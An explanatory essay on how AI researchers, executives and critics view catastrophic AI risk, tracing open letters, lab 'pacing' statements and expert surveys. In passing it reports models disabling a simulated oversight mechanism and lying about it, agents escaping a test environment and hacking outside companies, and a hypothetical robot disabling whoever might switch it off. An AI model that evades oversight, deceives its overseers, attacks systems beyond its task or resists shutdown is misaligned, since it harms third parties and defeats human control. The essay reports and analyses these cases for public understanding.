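# What Elites and Experts Think About Catastrophic AI Risk, and Why Concern Does Not Always Become Policy

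## What is the difference between accepting a risk and treating it as a priority?

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that advanced AI systems cause harm on a global scale, such as the death of a tenth of humanity. Existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its own future. Discussion of both tends to focus on systems that do not yet exist. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. A person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe is informally called P(doom). Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI had a more than 10 percent chance of killing all humans within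 the next decade. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) quoted the post as evidence of what people inside the leading companies believe, but argued that they are wrong.

People who think an AI catastrophe is possible have in mind either loss of control or deliberate misuse by humans. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot restore it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) argue in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that severe cases would require systems capable of undermining control, a tendency in those systems to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. The tendency could come from misalignment, where a system's goals conflict with what its developers or users intended. Researchers have observed parts of this scenario in laboratories. When they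 gave models a goal to achieve "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Deliberate misuse does not require misalignment, only a capable model and a person who intends harm. Several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

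Doubters have several different reasons. Forlini (2026) interviewed Yann LeCun for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. LeCun shared computing's Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and is the only one of the three without deep worries. He attributed recent incidents, including the hacking of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, to leaky containment and called them "totally preventable". In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect organisations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones, so that a system which misreads its instructions would fail early. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle it. Marcus thinks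 superintelligence will presumably come, but has seen no convincing account of how it would get from having a motive to killing every human. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, blames the AI industry itself for the extinction story.

### Whose views, and why they might matter

Elites are people whose positions give them unusual influence over research, business or policy. The relevant groups here are AI researchers, academics in other fields, security officials, company executives and legislators. Their influence differs in kind. A researcher may know how a model works but have no say over its release, and legislators who can vote on the matter may be unable to judge the technical claims.

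Governments lean on expert opinion here partly because they have little else. Most countries, many advanced economies included, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel also describes an evidence dilemma: policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time it exists it may be too late. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said in the United Nations (2026) announcement of the report that science can at present offer no guarantee against catastrophe as AI grows more capable, whether the systems act alone or people with bad intentions use them. (Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, so the two documents are less independent of each other than their separate mandates suggest.)

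Executives and legislators matter because they would have to do most of the work of addressing AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts judged users and the general public most vulnerable to the risks, and judged developers of general-purpose AI and governments, regulators and standards bodies most responsible for addressing them.

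Elites can share a mistaken view of AI risk, and some have money or careers at stake. Their views are still worth measuring carefully because they affect policy whether or not they are correct.

### Five steps from opinion to policy

People who hear of a risk may not act on it. It helps to separate the process from hearing to acting into five steps, because each requires a different kind of evidence.

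| Step | Meaning | Evidence that measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Knowing of the risk and roughly what the argument for it is | Questions about familiarity with the terms and arguments |
| Acceptance | Granting that the risk is real and has a probability above zero | A probability question, or agreement with a statement |
| Concern | Worrying about the risk, enough for it to come to mind | An unprompted question, or a scale of worry |
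| Prioritisation | Ranking the risk above other issues when time, money or political effort is limited | A ranking, or a question that allows only a few choices |
| Action | Committing money, authority or a vote | Budgets, votes, laws, delayed products |

Some people know the arguments for catastrophic AI risk and reject them. LeCun, for example, has heard them for years from two close colleagues. But many experts haven't had much exposure to them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)? (2025)* reports that many skilled machine learning researchers had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with the ideas were also the least concerned. Familiarity may increase concern, but people who already worry also have more reason to read about safety, and the correlation is consistent with both explanations.

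Accepting a risk only means believing it could happen, so someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million accepts the risk, as does someone who puts it at one in two. A pollster who asks for a probability also brings up the topic, so a senator who answers "5 percent" may not have thought about AI that month and may not think about it again. To measure salience, meaning how readily an issue comes to mind without prompting, a researcher has to ask questions that don't name the issue.

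Political scientists usually measure salience by asking people to name the most important problem facing their country. *Who prioritises what?*, a study of voters, repeats the complaint that the question's meaning is unclear. In *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, Jennings and Wlezien (2011) examined a variant that asks about the most important "issue". They found that the answers mostly reflect how people judge the state of a problem at the time, and concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive". Measurement is probably even harder for AI catastrophe, because it has not happened and people have no current state to judge. An unprompted question may well understate how much they think it matters.

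Salience can also change while beliefs stay the same. Good Authority, a political science site, points out that an economic crisis or a pandemic can drive immigration out of voters' minds even though nothing about immigration has changed. Something similar seems to have happened with AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that worry about AI peaked in 2023–2024, and that its opportunities, not its risks, then drove many political decisions in 2025–2026. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and television began covering extinction again. Neither shift in attention shows that anyone's P(doom) changed.

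People can be concerned about any number of risks at once, but making one a priority means ranking it above others. Many polls blur this distinction. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a statement signed by hundreds of researchers and executives. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and set that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. When the polling firm YouGov put the same wording to 1,001 US voters that July, 70 percent agreed, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event (2026)*; among 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024 the figure was about 40 percent. Although the statement uses the word "priority", a voter can agree with it, agree again about pandemics and nuclear war, and never have to say which of them should get the next billion dollars.

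Saeri and colleagues asked experts both kinds of question. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were. When each expert could pick three top concerns, AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8 percent chose them. The two rankings also differed in places. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use, for example, came eighth among top concerns and twentieth by severity.

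The design of the questions limits what that contrast can show. If respondents' three picks had been spread evenly over the 24 risks, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5 percent of them. The leading risk got about twice that share, and the shares were low partly because each respondent had only three picks. Experts estimated probabilities only for risks within their expertise, whereas everyone ranked the whole list. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a far lower threshold than the death of a tenth of humanity. Every option was an AI risk, so the ranking cannot show where these experts would place AI against war, poverty or climate change, which is the comparison a finance minister faces.

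Giving a risk low priority may reflect careful judgement rather than a lack of courage. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI develops as earlier technologies did, inequality, job losses and concentrated power become "far more important" than the catastrophic risks. Someone could also accept that a risk is sizeable but rank it below a smaller problem that costs little to fix. Other reasons for the gap between belief and priority, such as career pressure or short-term thinking, reflect less well on the people involved.

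Even someone who sincerely treats a risk as a priority may not act on it, because they may lack the power to act alone. In July 2026 chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a statement warning of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond human understanding or control. The statement, published by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. The signatures are good evidence that the signatories accept the risk and decent evidence that they are concerned about it. Whether anything follows depends on budgets and laws that they do not control. They do control their own companies' spending, which would be a harder test of how they rank the risk.

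People's votes and budgets are also poor evidence of what they believe about extinction. A legislator may vote for an AI safety bill to protect children from chatbots, to please a party leader or to embarrass a rival, and a company may add safeguards because its lawyers fear a lawsuit.

### Median and mean

Probability questions supply most of the numbers in this field, and the numbers that reach the newspapers are nearly always summaries of many answers. Suppose that nine researchers give these estimates of P(doom), in percent:

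0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 40, 90

The median is the middle answer when the answers are listed in order. Four answers are below 5 and four are above it, so the median is 5 percent. The mean is the total, 168, divided by the number of answers, 9, which is about 19 percent. Two newspapers could accurately describe the same nine people, one reporting that the typical researcher sees a 5 percent risk and the other that researchers on average see a 19 percent risk.

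The mean is higher than the median because of a few high answers. The two highest contribute 130 of the 168 points, and only three of the nine people gave a figure above the mean. If the most worried researcher had said 50 instead of 90, the mean would drop to about 14 and the median would not change. The median is therefore the better guide to what a typical respondent thinks. A planner who considered all nine equally credible and needed a single probability would have a reason to use the mean of 19, although a few careless or extreme answers can distort it more than the median. Neither figure shows how widely the answers ranged, from zero (two people) to 90 (one person).

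In surveys of AI researchers, high estimates pull the mean above the much-quoted median of 5 percent. Saeri and colleagues report probabilities as panel means, so a risk can cross their 10 percent line even if the typical expert gives it a lower probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to all of these figures because there is no record of similar past events, and no precise model, from which to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Averaging guesses does not solve this problem. The objection is serious when P(doom) is used in a cost-benefit calculation, but weaker when it is used in a study of opinion, where the aim is to measure the guesses themselves.

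## How have public positions on AI catastrophe changed since the mid-2010s?

The requests that people make in signed public statements, as opposed to confidential surveys, have changed a good deal since the mid-2010s. In 2015 the signatories of an open letter asked for more research. Later groups called for a pause and then a prohibition, and in 2026 the heads of the largest laboratories began asking governments to help slow them down. Some prominent scientists rejected the alarm throughout this period.

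### From a book to a set of principles, 2014–2017

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He argued that we can infer little about a system's goals from its intelligence, so a machine far more capable than people need not share any human value. He also argued that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off, since both would help it reach the goal. Earlier writers had made similar arguments, but Bostrom's book reached people with large audiences. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter that August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

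Neither Hawking nor Musk did AI research, and the open letter that followed was much milder than their warnings. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published it in January 2015. The letter recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial. It did not mention extinction, and few people in the field had any reason not to sign. Both men signed, but so did the founders of the AI company DeepMind, along with Hinton, Bengio and LeCun.

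Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, stated the opposing view two months later. He said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He saw no path from existing software to machines with wills of their own, and he thought talk of killer robots distracted people from the jobs AI would displace. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there. The two analogies differ on whether anyone was already working toward AGI. DeepMind had said publicly that it was trying to build AGI, but in 2015 most researchers thought the goal was decades off.

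In January 2017 FLI brought researchers, executives and scholars to Asilomar in California, where they adopted 23 principles, keeping only those that at least 90 percent of participants supported. One principle is that people must plan for the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to their expected impact. Another is that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, because experts have reached no consensus. More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers, including LeCun, signed them. The principles included the word "existential", which the 2015 letter had avoided, but did not commit anyone to a date, a budget or a limit.

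### A pause and a priority, 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and FLI published a new letter about a week later. The signatories called on all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. Bengio, Russell, Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed. The request named an action, a threshold and a length of time, so anyone could check whether companies complied. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) recalls that they did not. Musk set up a new AI company, xAI, the same month he signed.

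Some people who ignored the letter thought the risk was real. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody could have used the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so, in his view, studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". The argument is reasonable for alignment research, but weaker against signatories who wanted the six months for writing rules, which does not require a dangerous model to experiment on.

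Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Part of his reason was that many copies of a digital model can learn different things at once and then share all of it, which brains cannot do. That July, Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that he had once expected human-level AI to take decades or a century, but now thought it might take only years or a few decades. Both men had spent their careers building the technology, so they were hard to dismiss as outsiders who did not understand it.

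The Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement at the end of May, four weeks after Hinton's departure. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic. These three executives had not signed the March letter, whose proposed pause would have bound their companies. The signatories of the May statement made a stronger claim about danger, putting extinction in the first few words, but they asked for less. The 22-word statement includes no call for a pause or a law, so an executive could sign it and still start a larger training run without breaking any promise.

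### A prohibition, and then pacing

On 22 October 2025, the signatories of FLI's next statement went much further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The text, reprinted in the AI Safety Newsletter, sets two conditions for lifting the ban: "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The pause proposed in 2023 would have ended after a fixed time, whereas this ban would last until both conditions were met, possibly forever. But it would cover only superintelligence, not existing systems.

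The coalition was also broader. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported that more than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities had signed initially. The total later passed 50,000. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the signatories Hinton and Bengio, five Nobel laureates, former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice, and former Trump aide Steve Bannon. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who had all signed the extinction statement, did not sign this one.

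Amodei's public position at that time differed from FLI's. In January 2026 he criticised "doomerism", meaning a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk, and complained that some of the least sensible voices had demanded extreme measures in 2023–2024 without the evidence to justify them. Events that spring and summer moved the companies closer to their critics, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists several. In April Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model could find and exploit flaws in widely used software, including flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades. In June it became the first leading laboratory to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, and said its model Claude now wrote more than 80 percent of its code. In July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least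 two outside companies.

In July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to help build tools for pacing AI development. The first version had 1,171 signatories, and Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

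The letter's request covered only automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems largely carry out themselves. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the requested tools as a way to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary". The letter did not call for a pause or a ban. Unlike the earlier statements, it admitted that every company and country, including the signatories' own employers, is under pressure not to slow down alone.

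By September some of the same people thought slowing down had become necessary. OpenAI was the first to say so. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes its view that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. Three days later, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for changing his position. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

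Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the access of an employee, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic to the evaluators at once. The rest depended on others. The responses came within nine hours, in the account of Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. (Berkowitz adds that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, which overlooks his signature on the 2023 letter.)

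Other leaders objected immediately. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, advised developers to "run as fast as you can", according to a *Guardian* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, warned that a slowdown would let China catch up. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic". Amodei accepted part of Sacks's point, writing that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed.

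The laboratory heads returned to the subject on 30 November in more detail and with less agreement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation with risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He still called stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, describe the speed limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to develop the next one. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman instead wanted a shared limit on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans, with companies proving their safeguards before each new threshold. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Their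 proposal is closer to FLI's 2025 position than to Amodei's, because it concerns how capable AI should become as well as how fast it should develop.

People more worried than Amodei were not satisfied. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei opens by asserting, more than arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Some of Amodei's and Altman's own employees seem to be among the more worried. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted to stop training new models altogether. The sources were anonymous, so readers cannot tell how many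 employees hold each view or how the reporter found the sources.

Fortune (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". By contrast, several of Mills's sources said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Both could be right if Marks meant senior researchers and Mills's sources meant the people who run the business.

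### Those who did not move

LeCun signed the 2015 letter and the 2017 principles, but not the pause letter or the extinction statement. His main argument has changed little. In a 2019 essay for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that the drive to dominate comes from evolution in social animals, not from intelligence itself, so a machine would have it only if someone built it in. Russell replied online with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Even without a drive to dominate, the robot's best plan for getting the coffee would include disabling anyone who might switch it off, if it could. LeCun answered that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, and that engineers would correct the faults they found, as they do with other machines.

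Each side interprets the Hugging Face incident much as it interpreted the coffee robot. In Amodei's view, the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could do catastrophic damage. LeCun blames leaky containment, which explains how the agents got out but not why they went on to attack other companies' computers. Amodei's forecast, however, assumes that capabilities will grow faster than developers can fix either the containment or the agents, and LeCun has no reason to accept that assumption.

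LeCun also questions Amodei's motives. The Chinese news site 观察者网, in *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), reported that on 22 November he accused Amodei of having exaggerated the danger of AI for seven years in order to outlaw open models, which anyone can download and run. One good example in LeCun's favor is OpenAI's decision in February 2019, when Amodei was a research executive there, to withhold the full version of its model GPT-2 as too dangerous to release. That alarm was premature. When Cornell researchers later tested how credible people found the model's writing, the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, and a version half its size, which OpenAI had already released, scored 6.72.

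The rest of the charge is harder to support. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that uncontrolled release of models would lead somewhere very dangerous, but he has since written that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", as Willison notes. A bad prediction about GPT-2 is also weak evidence about systems that can hack into companies, though it does give people a reason to ask for better evidence the next time Amodei warns of a danger.

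Other critics object less to the probability of catastrophe than to the attention it gets. The pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper on large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written the paper, responded within days. They wrote that the real harms were already happening, as companies exploited workers and took data on a huge scale, synthetic media spread, and power became concentrated in a few hands. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds hid who was responsible. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* similarly argued that talk of doomsday helps companies and delays regulation of the AI already in use.

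Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied that societies can deal with several risks at once. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later tested the claim of distraction. In their experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, reading about existential risk made participants more worried about it but no less worried about present harms. This rebuts the charge for public concern but not for legislatures, where time a committee spends on extinction is unavailable for issues such as biased hiring software.

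Narayanan and Kapoor offer the most developed alternative. In *AI as Normal Technology* they separate the invention of a method from its use in products and from the slow changes in law, training and working habits that let organisations benefit from it. Electricity took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings, and they expect AI to spread at a similar pace. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a system gains power only if people give it access, so society can control a highly capable system without first solving alignment. They therefore oppose most of what FLI's signatories want. They think limiting who may build advanced AI would concentrate it in a few companies and leave everyone else exposed if those failed, whereas stronger cyberdefences and public health systems would help against many threats, including unforeseen ones.

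The events of 2026 cast some doubt on one part of this argument. Slow adoption protects people when customers decide whether to trust a system, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test, before they had any customers. The companies had also been quick to adopt AI for their own research, as the share of Anthropic's code written by Claude suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly respond that nobody was hurt and little money was lost, as Amodei himself says, and that the companies tightened their procedures afterwards. In November 2025 the two published an essay with the team that wrote "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over its own development. Both sides agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed a strong form of AGI within a few years. They disagree about whether that will happen.

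### What a signature proves

A long list of signatures can show that concern exists among well-informed people, but not how common it is. The 1,171 people who first signed *Pacing the Frontier* worked for companies that together employ several hundred thousand people, most of whom do not work on advanced AI and many of whom may never have seen the letter. Organisers also usually approach people they expect to agree. Some names may be false, as some were in early versions of the 2023 pause letter, including LeCun's.

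People who sign the same statement also differ in what they believe. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. Relatively few were mainly afraid for humanity's survival, and most didn't expect a pause. Many wanted to slow the competition between companies or start a public discussion. The comments on *Pacing the Frontier* also vary widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", while Laura Weidinger of Google wrote about governance and the public interest and did not mention catastrophe.

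How strongly a signature suggests that the signer is worried depends on how much more likely worried people are to sign than unworried people. Suppose that half the staff of a hypothetical laboratory are seriously worried, and a letter circulates that they can sign without consequences. Sixty percent of the worried staff sign it, as do 20 percent of the others, who think it sounds reasonable or want to please a colleague. Worried staff are then three times as likely to sign, so an outsider who sees a signature should raise the probability that the signer is worried from 50 to 75 percent.

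Now suppose that speaking out means resigning and giving up shares in the company. Perhaps 2 percent of the worried staff would do it, and 0.05 percent of the rest. Worried staff are then 40 times as likely to speak out, and the probability that someone who does so is worried rises to about 98 percent. Silence is almost no evidence in this case, because the probability that someone who stays is worried falls only from 50 to 49.5 percent. Hinton is a real example. He did not sign the pause letter, and he explained afterwards that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had quit.

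Several people have made sacrifices to speak out. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were already resigning in protest or going public in February 2026, according to Axios (2026). *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that Coxon gave up his equity when he left Anthropic. Sacrifices like these are strong evidence that a person is sincere, but not that they are right, and one Democrat in a senior committee post told Solender flatly that Coxon was wrong.

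Company leaders' motives are harder to judge because a warning can serve their business. Sacks calls Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argues that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which a large laboratory can absorb and a small company with many custom models cannot. Warning that a product is dangerous also suggests that it is powerful. But a warning that the product could escape control may also deter investors. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how both companies, which were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, had to convince investors that business was sound while assuring governments that the risks were acceptable. The sceptics have commercial interests too. Huang sells the chips, and LeCun now runs a company, AMI Labs, which he discussed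 with Forlini in the same interview as his views on extinction. Commercial interest explains little about Hinton's or Bengio's positions.

The most useful evidence of companies' positions is what they give up. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra over possible cybersecurity risks (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026), while Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). The delay also gave the company time to protect the model from theft, which it would want to do anyway. In the same month, an outside group found that Anthropic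 was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026), a pace at which a company can lose six weeks and still be ahead of its old schedule.

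## What have repeated surveys of AI researchers found?

Unlike open letters, which mostly attract people who agree with them, surveys can also reach people who disagree, if the organisers contact everyone in a defined group, such as researchers who published at a particular conference, and keep the answers anonymous. Several teams have surveyed AI researchers in roughly this way since 2012. The best-known result is that the typical researcher puts the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent. That figure was the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though researchers' forecasts for the arrival of very advanced AI moved 13 years closer between the last two surveys.

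### An early poll, 2012–2013

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups: people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people invited, 170 (31 percent) answered. The poll asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave even odds that it would arrive by a date between 2040 and 2050.

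Respondents then divided 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity. On average they gave 13 percent to "on balance bad" and 18 percent to "extremely bad". People from the AGI conferences, who supplied 72 of the 170 answers, gave 24 percent to "extremely bad", while the 29 most-cited authors who replied gave it 8 percent. The most-cited authors are a very small sample, but they are probably a better guide to the field, because the AGI group had chosen to spend several days on a subject that most AI researchers then ignored.

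The 18 percent figure is a mean and the later 5 percent figure is a median, so the difference between them is not evidence that researchers became less concerned.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the closest thing the field has to a time series. Katja Grace has led it each time, and most of the questions have stayed the same. In 2016 her team wrote to 1,634 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 answered. In the summer of 2022 the team wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at the same two conferences and received 738 responses.

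The October 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 responses. The team looked for the email address of every author from six leading venues, found 18,459 working addresses, and offered each person $50. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in October 2025, reports the 2022 and 2023 results together.

These surveys define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) more strictly than the earlier poll did. It arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", whether or not anyone chooses to use them. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10 percent chance within 10 years. The team fits a curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50 percent.

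For the question about outcomes, respondents assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and consider its overall effect on humanity "in the long run". As in the earlier poll, they divide 100 percent among five outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". By 2022 Grace thought the last category was ambiguous because people might be using it for disasters well short of extinction, as she explains in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022). She therefore added questions that ask for a single probability. The most general is how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw only one randomly chosen version of the extinction question, so fewer people answered each one.

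Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey in 2019 and published the forecasts in 2022. They wrote to 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and 524 took part. The respondents' median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent.

| Survey and question | Respondents (response rate) | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more | Gave zero | Even odds of HLMI by | Want more priority for safety research |
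|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, extremely bad outcome | 352 (21%) | 5% | – | – | – | 2061 | 49% |
| 2019, extremely bad outcome (Zhang and colleagues) | 524 (20%) | 2% | – | – | – | 2060 | 68% |
| 2022, extremely bad outcome | 738 (17%) | 5% | 14% | 48% | 25% | 2060 | 68% |
| 2022, extinction or disempowerment | 149 of the 738 | 5% | 15.7% | – | – | | |
| 2023, extremely bad outcome | 2,778 (15%) | 5% | 9% | 38% | – | 2047 | 70% |
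| 2023, extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 of the 2,778 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% | – | | |

Dashes mark figures that the main reports do not state. The most important missing figure is the share of researchers who gave the worst outcome zero probability, since they reject the risk altogether. The only published share is a quarter of respondents, in 2022. In 2023, 64 percent of respondents gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcome, so at most 36 percent can have given the worst outcome zero.

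Zhang's 2 percent may not mean that concern dipped in 2019, because the survey asked a different question. Zhang's team defined human-level machine intelligence as machines that could do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. Machines that fall short of people on a tenth of those tasks are less alarming to imagine than machines that beat people at everything. The survey may also have drawn somewhat less worried people. Nobody asked both versions of the question in the same year, so the effects of the definition and the sample can't be separated.

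The medians also hide wide disagreement. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reexamined the 1,321 answers to the extinction question and found that the middle 90 percent ranged from 0 to 70 percent. Individual researchers were often uncertain too. In 2023, 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. One in ten of all respondents gave it at least 25 percent, according to the preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

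A researcher who gives a 5 percent chance of disaster may still be dismissive of other people's fears. In 2023, 55 percent of those asked attributed people's concerns about future risks from AI "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research, down slightly from 59 percent in 2022.

### What more priority for safety means

Support for safety research rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 68 percent in 2019, when Zhang's team asked the same question, and to 70 percent in 2023. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the open letters of 2023 hardly changed the figure.

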